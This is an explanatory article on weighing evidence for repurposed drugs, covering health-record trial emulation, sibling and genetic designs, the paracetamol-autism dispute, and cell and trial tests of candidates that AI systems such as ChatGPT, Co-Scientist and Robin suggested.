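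Researchers can design the randomised trial that would answer the question and then copy it as closely as possible in existing health records. Epidemiologists call this target trial emulation. The researchers specify who is eligible, which treatments to compare, when follow-up starts and what counts as the outcome. They then look for patients who met the criteria on the day they started either the drug or an alternative. Follow-up starts the same day, so the time patients had to survive before their first dose isn't counted in the drug's favour. Comparing people who started different drugs for the same condition also reduces confounding by indication.

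Since nobody assigned the treatments at random, the researchers adjust for differences between the groups. They often use a propensity score, which is each patient's estimated probability of getting the drug, given age, illnesses and other recorded characteristics. Adjusting this way assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the choice of drug and the outcome. That assumption fails when, for example, a doctor decides against a drug because the patient looks frail but doesn't record the frailty.

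Careful emulations can produce results close to those of randomised trials. The RCT-DUPLICATE project emulated 32 such trials using US insurance data, and its results had a correlation of 0.82 with those of the trials. For the 16 trials it could emulate most closely, the correlation was 0.93. But those trials mostly tested drugs in their usual uses, where the records are best.

Screening many drugs at once is riskier. In *High-throughput target trial emulation for Alzheimer’s disease drug repurposing with real-world data*, Zang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) emulated trials of thousands of medications and highlighted five as possible treatments. Two were the stomach-acid drugs omeprazole and pantoprazole. A 2016 German study of insurance records had linked this class of drugs to a 44% higher risk of dementia. It is very unlikely that both links are causal.

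Many repurposing studies use much cruder comparisons. *Computational drug repurposing based on electronic health records* (Zong, Wen and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 33 of them. Six had no method for assessing how well the drugs performed, and only 13 used more than one kind of evaluation. One study suggested the asthma drug theophylline and the painkiller celecoxib for glaucoma because 0.11% of patients taking theophylline and 0.058% of those taking celecoxib had glaucoma, lower rates than in healthy people. Age or incomplete records could easily explain the difference.

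### Siblings and negative controls

For drugs taken in pregnancy, researchers can compare siblings whose mother took the drug in one pregnancy but not in another. Siblings have the same parents, share about half of their genetic variation and usually grow up in the same home, so the comparison removes the influence of many differences between families. The method assumes that nothing else relevant changed between the pregnancies. It fails if, for example, the mother took the drug because of an infection that also affected the baby. It also discards most of the data, since only families whose children differ in both exposure and diagnosis provide information about the drug's effect. Finally, it magnifies the bias caused by errors in recording who took the drug.

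A negative control repeats the analysis in a situation where the drug can't affect the outcome. If the link remains, something else must be producing it. In one American study, older people vaccinated against flu were much less likely to die in winter, but the difference was even larger before the flu season began. The vaccine can't prevent flu that isn't circulating, so healthier people must have been more likely to get vaccinated.

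This test assumes that the control has the same biases as the main comparison. A control with less bias can give false reassurance. A control can also raise a false alarm. For example, if people who took a drug before pregnancy tended to keep taking it, the earlier use is partly a proxy for use during pregnancy.

### Genetic evidence

Mendelian randomisation relies on the fact that parents pass on their gene variants more or less at random. If a variant weakens the protein that a drug blocks, people who inherit it have in effect taken a mild version of the drug since conception. Their wealth, habits and doctors had no influence on who got it. The simplest estimate is a ratio:

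effect of the exposure on disease = variant's effect on disease / variant's effect on the exposure.

If a genetic variant lowers LDL cholesterol by 0.2 mmol/L and the log odds of a heart attack by 0.1, the estimated effect is a fall of 0.5 in the log odds for each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL, or about 39% lower odds. The method can also provide evidence against a causal link. People with high levels of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, have more heart attacks, but people with variants that raise it don't, so the protein is probably not a cause.

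The method assumes that the variant changes the exposure, is unrelated to confounders such as ancestry, and affects the disease only through that exposure. The last assumption often fails because many genes have several effects, and no statistical check can fully confirm it. The effect of a small lifelong difference in exposure may also poorly predict the effect of a full dose started at age 70.

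Colocalisation tests whether the same genetic variant affects both the protein and the disease. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so one variant may change the protein while its neighbour changes the risk of disease. The standard method assigns a probability to each of five possibilities for a stretch of DNA: it affects neither the protein nor the disease, only the protein, only the disease, both through different variants, or both through the same one. Researchers commonly look for a probability of at least 80% for the last. The basic version assumes no more than one causal variant for each trait in the region, and with small samples the results are often inconclusive. Even a shared variant may affect the disease by some route other than the protein.

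Drug mechanisms with genetic support seem more likely to succeed, although most still fail. Minikel and colleagues reported in 2024 that they were 2.6 times as likely as mechanisms without such support to get from clinical development to approval.

### Why different tests count for more together

Suppose three tests would each support a false link 30% of the time. If they fail for unrelated reasons, all three will be wrong only 2.7% of the time. If they share a weakness, that figure could be as high as 30%. Agreement between a sibling study and a genetic study is therefore much more convincing than agreement between two ordinary comparisons, even large ones, of users with non-users.

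Epidemiologists call this triangulation, and it is easy to overstate what it shows. Prada, Ritz and colleagues (2025) argued in *Evaluation of the evidence on acetaminophen use and neurodevelopmental disorders* that three kinds of evidence supported the same conclusion: studies that followed pregnant women and their children, studies that measured the drug in blood or other samples, and animal experiments. But measuring the drug in samples only shows more accurately who took it, not why they took it, so the first two kinds of study are open to the same confounding.

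### Paracetamol in pregnancy and autism

Paracetamol (acetaminophen or Tylenol in the US) is the painkiller doctors usually recommend in pregnancy. An AI system that reads the literature would find plenty of support for the claim that taking it during pregnancy causes autism in the child. Earlier meta-analyses put the increase in risk at about 19%. The drug also crosses the placenta and raises markers of oxidative stress in the brains of fetal animals, which suggests a mechanism.

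Prada and colleagues searched the literature up to February 2025 and found 46 studies of the drug and children's brain development. Of these, 27 found a significant link to some disorder, nine found none and four found a lower risk. The studies were too different to pool, so the researchers gave no overall estimate. They considered a causal relationship plausible but not established, and recommended the lowest effective dose for the shortest time. The paper discloses that its senior author, Andrea Baccarelli, had been an expert witness for families suing over the drug.

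The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because only eight of the 46 entries concern autism and some entries overlap. One Swedish study accounts for four entries because the reviewers counted its results for autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) separately, then counted the sibling analysis for each as another entry. Several studies also used the same Norwegian cohort, although the reviewers' rules excluded repeated results from the same cohort.

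The quality ratings also favoured positive results. The reviewers rated the Swedish study's ordinary analysis at low risk of bias from confounding and its sibling analysis at probably high risk, even though comparing siblings removes confounding that the ordinary analysis can't. They also scored evidence as stronger if the effect was large or the risk rose with the dose, so a study that correctly found no effect would score lower. That may help explain why the review found that studies it rated higher were more likely to report a link.

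Ahlqvist, Sjöqvist and colleagues (2024), in *Acetaminophen Use During Pregnancy and Children’s Risk of Autism*, followed 2,480,797 children born in Sweden from 1995 to 2019. By the age of ten, 1.53% of children whose mothers had taken acetaminophen during pregnancy had an autism diagnosis, compared with 1.33% of the others, a relative difference of about 15%. After adjustment for the mothers' health and circumstances, the hazard ratio was 1.05 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.08). A hazard ratio compares how fast new diagnoses occur in two groups, and 1 means no difference. When siblings were compared with each other, the ratio was 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04). For ADHD, the sibling comparison lowered the ratio from 1.07 to 0.98.

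By the earlier formula, a trait that doubles the risk of autism would produce a ratio of 1.05 if 26% of users and 20% of non-users had the trait. Genes could easily produce such a gap. *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder* (2026) describes a study that scored mothers on their genetic risk of ADHD. The odds that a mother took paracetamol late in pregnancy rose by 11% for each standard deviation increase in the score.

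The critics' best objection is that the Swedish records missed most of the users. Midwives asked about medicines in general, without mentioning paracetamol, and recorded it in about 7.5% of pregnancies. Other Swedish studies from the same period found that 56% to 63% of women took it. Prada and colleagues conclude that more than five in six users may have ended up in the unexposed group, which would hide part of any real effect. If the drug multiplies the risk by R, and a share m of the supposedly unexposed mothers took it, then

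observed ratio = R / (1 − m + mR).

If half of all the mothers took the drug, m is about 46%, and a true increase of 20% would appear as 10%. The same correction raises the upper end of the sibling interval only from 1.04 to about 1.08. But a woman who takes paracetamol in one pregnancy is likely to take it in the next, so m may be much higher among siblings. If m were 80%, a true increase of 24% would still fit the data. The Swedish study alone therefore can't exclude a modest effect.

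Prada and colleagues also point out that sibling studies can be very small. In *Acetaminophen use during pregnancy and offspring attention deficit hyperactivity disorder*, Gustavson, Ystrom and colleagues (2021) found that a link with ADHD disappeared when they compared Norwegian siblings, but only 34 pairs differed in long-term use of the drug. An earlier analysis of the same cohort, with 134 differing pairs, found worse development in the exposed siblings. The Swedish analysis is harder to dismiss as too small, because it still included more than 31,000 participants, according to *Paracetamol in Pregnancy* (2026).

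In The Transmitter's *Acetaminophen use during pregnancy does not increase child’s chance of having autism*, Brian Lee and his colleagues on the Swedish team accept part of the criticism, agreeing that comparing siblings can magnify biases. They add that the difference in the full cohort was so small that unmeasured confounders could easily have caused it.

Three more national or regional studies appeared in 2026.

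| Place | Children in the full study | Autism, unrelated children | Autism, siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (2024) | 2,480,797 | 1.05 (1.02 to 1.08) | 0.98 (0.93 to 1.04) |
| Taiwan (2026) | 2,092,926 | Raised | No overall link |
| Denmark (2026) | 1,506,155 | 1.03 (0.95 to 1.12) | 1.09 (0.91 to 1.27) |
| Hong Kong (2026) | 708,020 | Slightly raised | 1.00 (0.91 to 1.11) |

In the Taiwanese study, the hazard ratio for autism was 1.75 when only the older sibling had been exposed and 0.74 when only the younger one had, according to epocrates' *Maternal acetaminophen study finds no consistent link to child neurodevelopment* (2026). The drug can't plausibly cause autism in older siblings and prevent it in younger ones. The researchers concluded that other biases "prevent firm conclusions from being drawn using the sibling design" (quoted in Drug Topics, 2026).

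Older siblings in these families may have got more diagnoses for some unrelated reason, which would raise the first ratio and lower the second by the same factor. A rough way to cancel that factor is to multiply the two ratios and take the square root. For ADHD, where the ratios were 1.33 and 0.75, this gives 1.00. For autism it gives 1.14, with an interval from about 0.93 to 1.39, so the Taiwanese data are consistent with no effect but don't rule out a moderate one. The calculation assumes that birth order mattered equally in both sets of families.

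The Danish study counted only prescriptions, which 2.1% of the children's mothers had, so it must have missed many women who bought the drug themselves. According to Contemporary OB/GYN (2026), the researchers wrote that an increase of more than 12% was unlikely, but that is the upper limit for unrelated children, and the limit for siblings is 27%.

The Hong Kong data best answer the complaint about missing users, because about 43% of the children there had a recorded exposure, according to Science News' *Acetaminophen in pregnancy shows no link to autism or ADHD, again*. The sibling analysis for autism covered 124,333 children. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Prenatal Acetaminophen (Paracetamol) Use and the Risk of Autism*, also used a negative control and found a positive link with use of the drug before pregnancy, although a dose taken before conception can't reach a fetus. Women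 who used the drug earlier may have used it again while pregnant, but the result still suggests that the ordinary comparison partly reflects something about the mothers. Prada and colleagues report that in earlier ADHD studies with negative controls, the link with use during pregnancy remained.

Pooling the sibling estimates from Sweden, Denmark and Hong Kong gives a hazard ratio of about 0.99, with an interval from 0.95 to 1.04. Pooling can't remove a bias that all three share, but Hong Kong's records miss a much smaller share of paracetamol users than Sweden's, and the two estimates are nearly the same. The evidence now weighs clearly against paracetamol as an important cause of autism. A small effect, or one limited to long and heavy use, is harder to exclude.

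Reviews of the same literature still disagree. *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder* reported 18% higher odds of autism. Amorim, Delgado and colleagues (2026) replied in a letter to the journal, *Comments on*, that the result depended on one estimate that the reviewers had copied incorrectly. In *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link*, Dolan (2026) reports that another review found the apparent risks shrank once it set weaker studies aside. Prada and colleagues found the opposite. President Trump had already advised pregnant women against the drug in September 2025.

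### ChatGPT's candidates for Alzheimer's disease

In *Leveraging generative AI to prioritize drug repurposing candidates for Alzheimer's disease*, Yan, Grabowska and colleagues (2024) used patients' records to test drugs that a chatbot had suggested. In May 2023, the team at Vanderbilt University Medical Center asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, for the 20 most promising drugs to repurpose for Alzheimer's, then told it to check its list. They did this ten times, got 59 different drugs and kept the ten that came up most often, each in at least seven of the ten lists.

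They then looked for each drug in two sets of health records, Vanderbilt's and those of All of Us, a national research programme. People counted as exposed if their records showed the drug at least once by age 65. The team matched them with people who had never taken the drug, by sex, race, the illness the drug usually treats and the length of the record after 65. Follow-up ran from age 65 until an Alzheimer's diagnosis, the end of the record or age 75.

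| Drug | Usual use | Hazard ratio at Vanderbilt | Both sets combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin | Diabetes | 0.67 (0.54 to 0.82) | 0.67 (0.55 to 0.81) |
| Losartan | High blood pressure | 0.73 (0.57 to 0.92) | 0.76 (0.60 to 0.95) |
| Simvastatin | High cholesterol | Below 1, but within chance | 0.84 (0.73 to 0.98) |
| Minocycline | Infections | 0.34 (0.13 to 0.89) | Too few cases in All of Us |

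Two of the other drugs, bexarotene and nilotinib, had too few Alzheimer's cases to test in either set. The remaining four showed no significant effect.

Metformin's result is the strongest because it alone stays significant after the usual correction for testing ten drugs, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. Losartan's combined figure misses that threshold, and it is also doubtful because the drug was associated with less Alzheimer's at Vanderbilt but slightly more in All of Us. The team combined the two results with a method that assumes the true effect is the same in both places, so the larger Vanderbilt sample largely determined the combined figure.

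The team dropped everyone who first took metformin after 65, a flaw that a target trial protocol would have exposed. Someone who stays well until 72 has seven years in which to start metformin and leave the comparison group, while someone who develops Alzheimer's at 67 has only two. The exclusion therefore removes healthy years from the comparison group and makes the drug look protective even if it does nothing. The team also matched people on how long their records continued after 65, which nobody could have known at 65 and which death or illness may have determined.

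Confounding also remains. Most people who take metformin have diabetes, so the right comparison is with people whose diabetes is equally severe. Yan and colleagues matched on whether a person had diabetes but not on how severe it was. Doctors also often avoid metformin in patients with poor kidney function, who may be at higher risk of dementia anyway. For metformin and simvastatin, the matched groups still differed noticeably in record length and illness. The team thought these differences would probably hide a benefit rather than create one, but acknowledged that unmeasured confounding could bias the results and that the study can't establish cause. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* (Hazra and Anandaram, 2026) likewise lists residual confounding and the lack of causal confirmation as its main limitations.

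The study shows even less about ChatGPT's ability to find treatments. All ten drugs were already well known as Alzheimer's candidates, and the team confirmed that each of the 59 drugs appeared in at least one paper on the subject. Wei-Qi Wei, who led the work, told Vanderbilt Health that the list was "surprisingly rational" and that some of the drugs were already under study. Yan and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which losartan did not slow brain shrinkage in people with Alzheimer's, although that doesn't settle whether it could prevent the disease.

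Three of the ten drugs that ChatGPT suggested for Alzheimer's looked protective, and Yan and colleagues took this as a sign that ChatGPT can pick good candidates. They could have checked this by running the same analysis on ten common drugs that nobody has proposed for Alzheimer's. If three of those had also looked protective, the study design would be at fault, and metformin's 33% reduction would deserve much less confidence.

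## What laboratory results, single patients and trials each add

Health records can test a suggestion only if many people have already taken the drug, as they had with metformin. For most new drug-disease pairs, nobody has, so the first direct evidence usually comes from cells in a dish. A cell experiment shows whether a compound, at a chosen concentration, changes one kind of cell within a few hours or days. A positive result gives the suggestion some biological basis, but it can't show that a patient would feel better or live longer.

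### Cell tests of the AI systems' suggestions

| Test | Who chose what to test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia | Oncologists picked 5 of the system's top 30 | A non-leukaemia cell line | 3 of 5 drugs active |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, only drugs with no earlier evidence | Experts picked 3 from the system's list | The same cell line | 1 of 3 clearly active |
| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | The system proposed 3 targets, a scientist 2 | Healthy tissue, scarred tissue and compounds already known to work | 2 of 3 against 0 of 2 |
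| Robin, macular degeneration, round one | The team took the system's top 5 | Cells with solvent alone | Y-27632, a laboratory compound, worked |
| Robin, macular degeneration, round two | The team tested 10 of the system's new picks | Cells with solvent alone | Ripasudil did best |

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, published in *Nature*, reports that Google's team limited the system to a list of 2,300 approved drugs for the leukaemia tests. Oncologists chose five of 30 candidates by weighing each drug's likely mechanism and the existing laboratory evidence. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin worked, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate did not. With only five drugs, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. Many drugs harm cancer cells at a high enough concentration, so it is also hard to know how much the system contributed.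 A fair test would include drugs picked at random and some of the 25 candidates that the oncologists passed over.

Testing a drug on the non-leukaemia cell line, TK6, shows whether it harms leukaemia cells in particular or cells in general. Binimetinib did well on this test. Its IC50, the concentration that halves the cells' growth, was as low as 2 nanomolar (nM) in three of the four leukaemia lines and much higher in TK6. But binimetinib had already shown limited efficacy in a phase II trial in leukaemia patients who had been through many other treatments. Co-Scientist proposed giving it earlier in the disease, which may be sensible, but the cell test provides no evidence for or against this. Cerivastatin is not an option for patients because Bayer withdrew it from sale in 2001 after it caused fatal muscle breakdown.

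The team then asked for drugs that nobody had tested against this leukaemia. Of the three that experts chose, nanvuranlat and leflunomide had little effect. The third, KIRA6, had an IC50 of 10 nM in one leukaemia line, KG-1a, and 180 nM in the control cells, TK6. The team describes this 18-fold gap as a potential "therapeutic window", a range of doses that would harm the cancer but spare healthy cells. The IC50s in the other three leukaemia lines were much higher, at 144, 870 and 1,750 nM, so KIRA6 was less potent in two of the four lines than in the control cells. One of those two was MOLM-13, which scientists had named in their example request to the system. KIRA6 also blocks KIT, a protein that drives some leukaemias, so its effect on KG-1a may not come from the mechanism that Co-Scientist proposed.

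Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford ran a better comparison, because it tested a person's choices alongside the software's (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025, *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*). The team grew tiny pieces of liver-like tissue from human stem cells and added TGFβ, a signalling protein that makes the tissue scar. Co-Scientist proposed blocking three kinds of protein that control gene activity, and Peltz picked two other targets after reading the literature. Blocking two of Co-Scientist's targets reduced scarring at concentrations that didn't harm the cells. The compound for its third target was toxic and had no benefit, and neither of Peltz's choices reduced scarring.

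Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) reports that two of the system's three choices succeeded and neither of the scientist's two did. If all five choices had been equally good, both successes would have been the system's by chance three times in ten. The best-known figure, a 91% reduction with the cancer drug vorinostat, refers to changes in how the cells pack their DNA, not to the amount of scarring. The researchers also added each drug at the same time as TGFβ, so they tested whether it prevents scars, whereas people with liver fibrosis already have them.

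In Robin's case, the size of the effect depended on who analysed the data. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how many fluorescent beads retinal cells swallowed. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil raised this number 7.5-fold compared with solvent alone, while a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold rise. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, a later account of the work, gives Robin's figure as 1.89-fold, much closer to the human result. Analysts of such data must decide which readings come from single living cells and which from debris or clumps, and those decisions can change the answer. A reviewer should check whether a person has repeated any analysis that an AI agent did.

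The experiment also differed from the disease in several ways. Robin had suggested using fragments of the eye's light-sensing cells, which retinal cells clear away in life, but the team used beads because they were available. The cells spent one hour with the drug and three more with the beads, whereas macular degeneration develops over years. In a note on the published version, also titled *Robin*, Ghareeb (2026) reports further tests in human retinal cells and a second compound, KL001, which nobody has given to a person.

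### How new were the ideas?

The preprint's abstract called ripasudil "a novel treatment" for dry macular degeneration. The published abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), refers more modestly to "promising therapeutic candidates". Ripasudil and Y-27632 both block the enzyme ROCK. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that Robin's search had turned up a paper in which Y-27632 improved the same process in retinal cells from human donors. Others had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of the disease, and Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues had already screened compounds for this effect in human retinal cells (*A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*, 2020). Robin's own step was to propose a marketed ROCK inhibitor for the dry form.

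The liver suggestions drew similar criticism. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told New Scientist in 2025 that researchers already knew such drugs were antifibrotic. A 2015 paper had named BRD4, one of the two successful targets, as a target for liver fibrosis and tested an inhibitor in mice. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the ideas from both Co-Scientist and Robin as "largely straightforward hypotheses".

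The novelty of a suggestion matters much more for judging the software than for judging the drug. Earlier papers by other laboratories are extra evidence, and a suggestion that several groups reached independently is probably more reliable than one that no human had thought of.

### Comparing the dish with the body

Many drugs that work in a dish fail in people because a safe dose never reaches the same concentration. Anyone vetting a suggestion can check this early, using the IC50 from the experiment and the peak blood level from the drug's label or published studies. Most drugs stick partly to proteins in the blood, and usually only the unbound part can act, so the comparison is

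coverage = (peak blood concentration × unbound fraction) / IC50.

A coverage of 1 means that the free drug briefly reaches the concentration that halved the activity in the dish. Treatment normally needs a higher concentration for longer.

In April 2020, Australian researchers reported that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, stopped the COVID-19 virus from multiplying in cells, with an IC50 of about 2 micromolar (µM). The usual dose gives a peak blood level of about 0.05 µM, which is 40 times too low. About 93% of the drug binds to blood proteins, so the free level is only about 0.0035 µM, or about 0.002 times the IC50. Large trials later found no worthwhile benefit.

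The calculation can be wrong in either direction, because some drugs build up in the diseased organ to levels above those in the blood, while others hardly reach it. Ripasudil is an eye drop that treats glaucoma at the front of the eye, but macular degeneration affects the retina at the back, so the relevant concentration is the one in the retina. Protein in the liquid around cells in a dish also binds some of the drug, so the free concentration there is lower than the stated one. A pharmacologist should do the final calculation, but a shortfall of a hundredfold or more is usually enough to drop the idea.

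### Hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19

Early cell experiments and modelling suggested that hydroxychloroquine, a drug for malaria and lupus, might treat COVID-19. In March 2020 Xueting Yao's team in Beijing reported that it inhibited the virus in monkey kidney cells with an IC50, the concentration that gives half the maximum inhibition, of 0.72 µM. Another Chinese laboratory got values between about 4 and 17 µM, depending on how much virus it added. Yao's team also used a computer model to estimate that the drug would build up in the lungs to many times the concentration needed to inhibit the virus.

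The cell result itself was the problem. In *Drug-induced phospholipidosis confounds drug repurposing for SARS-CoV-2*, Tummino, Rezelj and colleagues (2021) studied drugs that stop the virus in cells and also bind to human proteins called sigma receptors. Strong binding didn't predict a strong antiviral effect, and when they altered one molecule so that it no longer bound the receptors, it still stopped the virus. The active drugs were chemically similar, all greasy molecules that carry a positive charge.

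Such molecules collect inside a cell's compartments and disrupt how it processes fats, which then build up, a side effect called phospholipidosis. Viruses rely on the same fat-processing machinery to copy themselves, so a drug can slow a virus in a dish merely by disrupting that machinery. Across 16 drugs at six concentrations, more phospholipidosis was associated with less virus (R² = 0.65). In a further experiment that included hydroxychloroquine, the team stained the same cells for both phospholipidosis and viral protein. At 10 µM, the fat deposits had grown and the viral protein had almost vanished.

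The team then gave four of these drugs, not including hydroxychloroquine, to infected mice. Concentrations in the lungs were often 10 to 1,000 times the IC50, yet the drugs had little effect on the virus. The positive control, the antiviral remdesivir, reduced the amount of virus by a factor of 100 to 1,000. The groups had only four or five mice each, but a difference that large is hard to attribute to chance. The result also shows that reaching concentrations well above the IC50 is no evidence a drug will work if the IC50 measures an artefact.

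This probably misled a great many researchers. Tummino and colleagues reviewed 12 screens that had found 310 compounds active against the virus in cells, and 60% of them had the suspect chemistry. They classed a compound as suspect if its calculated fat-solubility score (cLogP) was at least 3 and its pKa, which reflects how readily the molecule picks up a positive charge, was at least 7.4. A chemist can look up both values in minutes. The rule identified 16 of 18 typical drugs of this kind that the team had tested, but it misses some with unusual structures, such as the antibiotic azithromycin. *Experimental and machine learning-based exploration of repurposed drugs reveals chemical features underlying phospholipidosis* describes tests of more than 5,000 drugs and a model that predicts the problem from a drug's structure.

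Diesendorf, Roll and colleagues (2023) dispute this explanation in *Drug-induced phospholipidosis is not correlated with the inhibition of SARS-CoV-2*. They point out that chloroquine, a close relative of hydroxychloroquine, fails to stop the virus in a line of human lung cells, while the antidepressant fluoxetine stops it both there and in slices of human lung. They argue that the result depends on the type of cell. This is plausible because the virus enters monkey kidney cells mainly through acidic compartments, which chloroquine makes less acidic, but human lung cells have an enzyme that lets it in by another route. Whichever explanation is right, researchers could have avoided the mistake by repeating the test in lung cells before anybody treated patients.

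Instead, people moved straight to a very small clinical study. In March 2020 a French team reported that hydroxychloroquine cleared the COVID-19 virus faster, comparing 20 treated patients with 16 others without random assignment. The team had started with 26 treated patients but left six out of the analysis, including three who had gone into intensive care and one who had died. The journal retracted the paper in December 2024.

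RECOVERY, the British trial that later tested baricitinib, produced a result within months. It randomly assigned 1,561 hospital patients to hydroxychloroquine and 3,155 to usual care alone. Within 28 days, 421 patients on the drug had died (27.0%), compared with 790 of the others (25.0%). The death rate ratio was 1.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.23, which is consistent with effects ranging from a 3% reduction in the death rate to a 23% increase. Patients on the drug were also less likely to leave hospital alive within 28 days (59.6% against 62.9%).

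### When one patient recovers

AARP's *How AI Is Repurposing Existing Drugs as New Remedies* describes the case of Allen Jones, a Canadian physician with the most severe form of Castleman disease. Chemotherapy, a stem cell transplant and several powerful drugs had all failed, and Jones had bought a cemetery plot. Jones's doctor then tried adalimumab, an arthritis drug that Every Cure's software had picked out, and most of the symptoms eased within weeks. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the case in February 2025, two years after treatment began, and Jones was still well when AARP published its article.

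A weaker example comes from slides for an August 2026 meeting on drug repurposing, held by the Reagan-Udall Foundation, which works with the FDA. SHINE syndrome is an extremely rare genetic disorder that affects children's movement, sleep and learning. Software from the US National Institutes of Health suggested many possible treatments, including guanfacine, a blood pressure drug. One young patient took it and reportedly improved in motor and social skills. The slides show the child's drawings before treatment and five months later, with a comment from the mother about "a real improvement".

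How much a recovery like this should change anyone's mind depends on how often it would have happened anyway. In terms of the likelihood ratio,

likelihood ratio = chance of this recovery if the drug works / chance of it if the drug does nothing.

Most young children draw better after five months. If 90% would improve on a drug that works and 80% would improve without it, improvement is only about 1.1 times as likely with the drug, so one child's improvement is weak evidence that it works. Guanfacine is also an approved treatment for ADHD, so the child may have drawn better because of improved concentration. That would be useful, but it would not be evidence that the drug treats the underlying disorder.

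At the other extreme, the same slides describe *Balamuthia*, an amoeba that kills more than 95% of people whose brains it infects. A laboratory screen of 2,177 drugs, done without AI, found that nitroxoline, a European antibiotic, killed the amoeba. A dying patient then took the drug and recovered. Later, a child who had been getting worse on the recommended treatment also recovered after taking it. If a working drug would save half of such patients, each recovery is evidence that the drug works, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.05 = 10.

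As evidence, Jones's recovery falls between laboratory results and trials. According to AARP, up to a quarter of people with this form of Castleman disease die within five years, so most survive at least that long. But Jones was far sicker than the average patient, several treatments had failed, and the improvement was quick and lasting. The recovery is good evidence that adalimumab helped Jones and a reason to test the drug in others, but it doesn't show what share of patients would respond.

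Several things can make a useless drug look good in one person. Patients tend to start a new drug when they are at their worst, and many would have improved without it. An earlier treatment may take effect late, or the doctor may change two things at once. Hope can alter how patients and parents rate symptoms, though it can't shrink a tumour. Sometimes only a laboratory value improves. The slides also include the case of a girl with a rare gene deletion whose level of the missing protein returned to normal on a drug that the software had suggested. That confirms the mechanism but doesn't show whether she can do more than before.

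Selective publication makes single-patient reports even less reliable. Suppose 20 doctors each try a useless drug on one patient, and each patient has a 5% chance of recovering anyway. The chance of at least one recovery is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and a journal will publish that case. It helps if doctors also report the patients who didn't improve. CURE ID, a free registry from the FDA and the National Institutes of Health, collects outcomes of off-label treatment. It holds about 1,500 cases submitted by clinicians, patients and carers, and many more from papers and health records.

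### Repeating the test in the same patient

An n-of-1 trial is a randomised trial with a single participant. The patient takes the drug for a period and a placebo for another, in random order, then repeats the pair several times. Neither the patient nor the doctor knows which is which until the end. If the drug does nothing, each pair has a 50% chance of favouring it, and the chance that all of k pairs do is

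(1/2)^k.

An ineffective treatment would beat the placebo in all five pairs by luck about 3% of the time. The random order also accounts for a child's normal development, since steady improvement favours whichever comes second in a pair, and that will sometimes be the placebo.

The method works when the disease is long-lasting and fairly stable, the drug acts quickly, and its effects wear off soon after the patient stops. Guanfacine for SHINE syndrome might qualify. The doctor would have to lower the dose gradually each time, because stopping suddenly can raise blood pressure. Someone who doesn't know the schedule would have to score the child's skills. Adalimumab for Jones would not qualify, because the drug stays in the body for weeks and nobody would ask Jones to risk a relapse for better evidence.

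The result of a single-patient trial applies only to that patient, but doctors can combine several such trials. In 2018 Dutch researchers combined trials of mexiletine, an old heart drug, in patients with rare inherited disorders that stop muscles from relaxing. Only 27 patients completed the trials, but because each had tried both the drug and a placebo, this was enough to show that mexiletine reduced stiffness.

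### Small trials with a stopping rule

Patients with advanced cancer usually can't alternate between a drug and a placebo. In the TAPUR trial, which the American Society of Clinical Oncology has run since 2016, researchers test approved cancer drugs for unapproved uses in patients whose tumours have a genetic change that the drug might target. All the patients get the drug being tested, and the researchers count how many have "disease control", meaning that the tumour shrinks substantially or stays stable for at least 16 weeks.

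TAPUR first enrols ten patients for each combination of drug, cancer type and genetic change. If fewer than two have disease control, that group closes. Otherwise the trial enrols 18 more, and the drug passes if at least 7 of the 28 have disease control. The designers consider a true disease control rate of 15% too low to pursue and 35% worth pursuing.

The chance that a drug with a true rate of 15% fails the first stage is the chance of no successes in ten plus the chance of exactly one:

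0.85¹⁰ + 10 × 0.15 × 0.85⁹ = 0.197 + 0.347 = 0.544.

It therefore passes about 46% of the time. The same method gives the other figures.

| True rate of disease control | Passes the first stage | Passes both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 46% | 10% |
| 25% | 76% | 51% |
| 35% | 91% | 85% |

Two successes in the first ten patients are weak evidence, because a drug with a 35% success rate is only twice as likely to get that far as one with a 15% rate. Passing both stages is much stronger evidence. Its likelihood ratio of about 8.7 would raise a 7.4% chance that the drug is this good to about 41%. The rule is most useful for dropping poor ideas after testing few patients. TAPUR stopped testing palbociclib, a breast cancer drug, in pancreatic and bile duct cancers after no patient in the first stage had disease control.

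TAPUR has no control group, so the meaning of a pass depends on whether 15% is the right benchmark. Some tumours grow slowly and would stay stable for 16 weeks without treatment. If that is true of a quarter of the patients, a drug that does nothing will have a true "disease control" rate of 25% and pass both stages about half the time. The estimate is also rough, because 7 out of 28 is 25% with a confidence interval from about 11% to 45%. TAPUR also tests many combinations, and about one in ten of those with a true rate of 15%, which is considered uninteresting, will pass, so a pass is a reason to run a larger trial.

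### What a large randomised trial settles

Random assignment removes the need to guess what would have happened without the treatment. Apart from chance differences, the treated and untreated groups start out alike in age, severity, habits and everything else, including things nobody measured. If enough patients take part and few drop out, a difference in outcome can be attributed to the treatment, even if nobody understands the mechanism.

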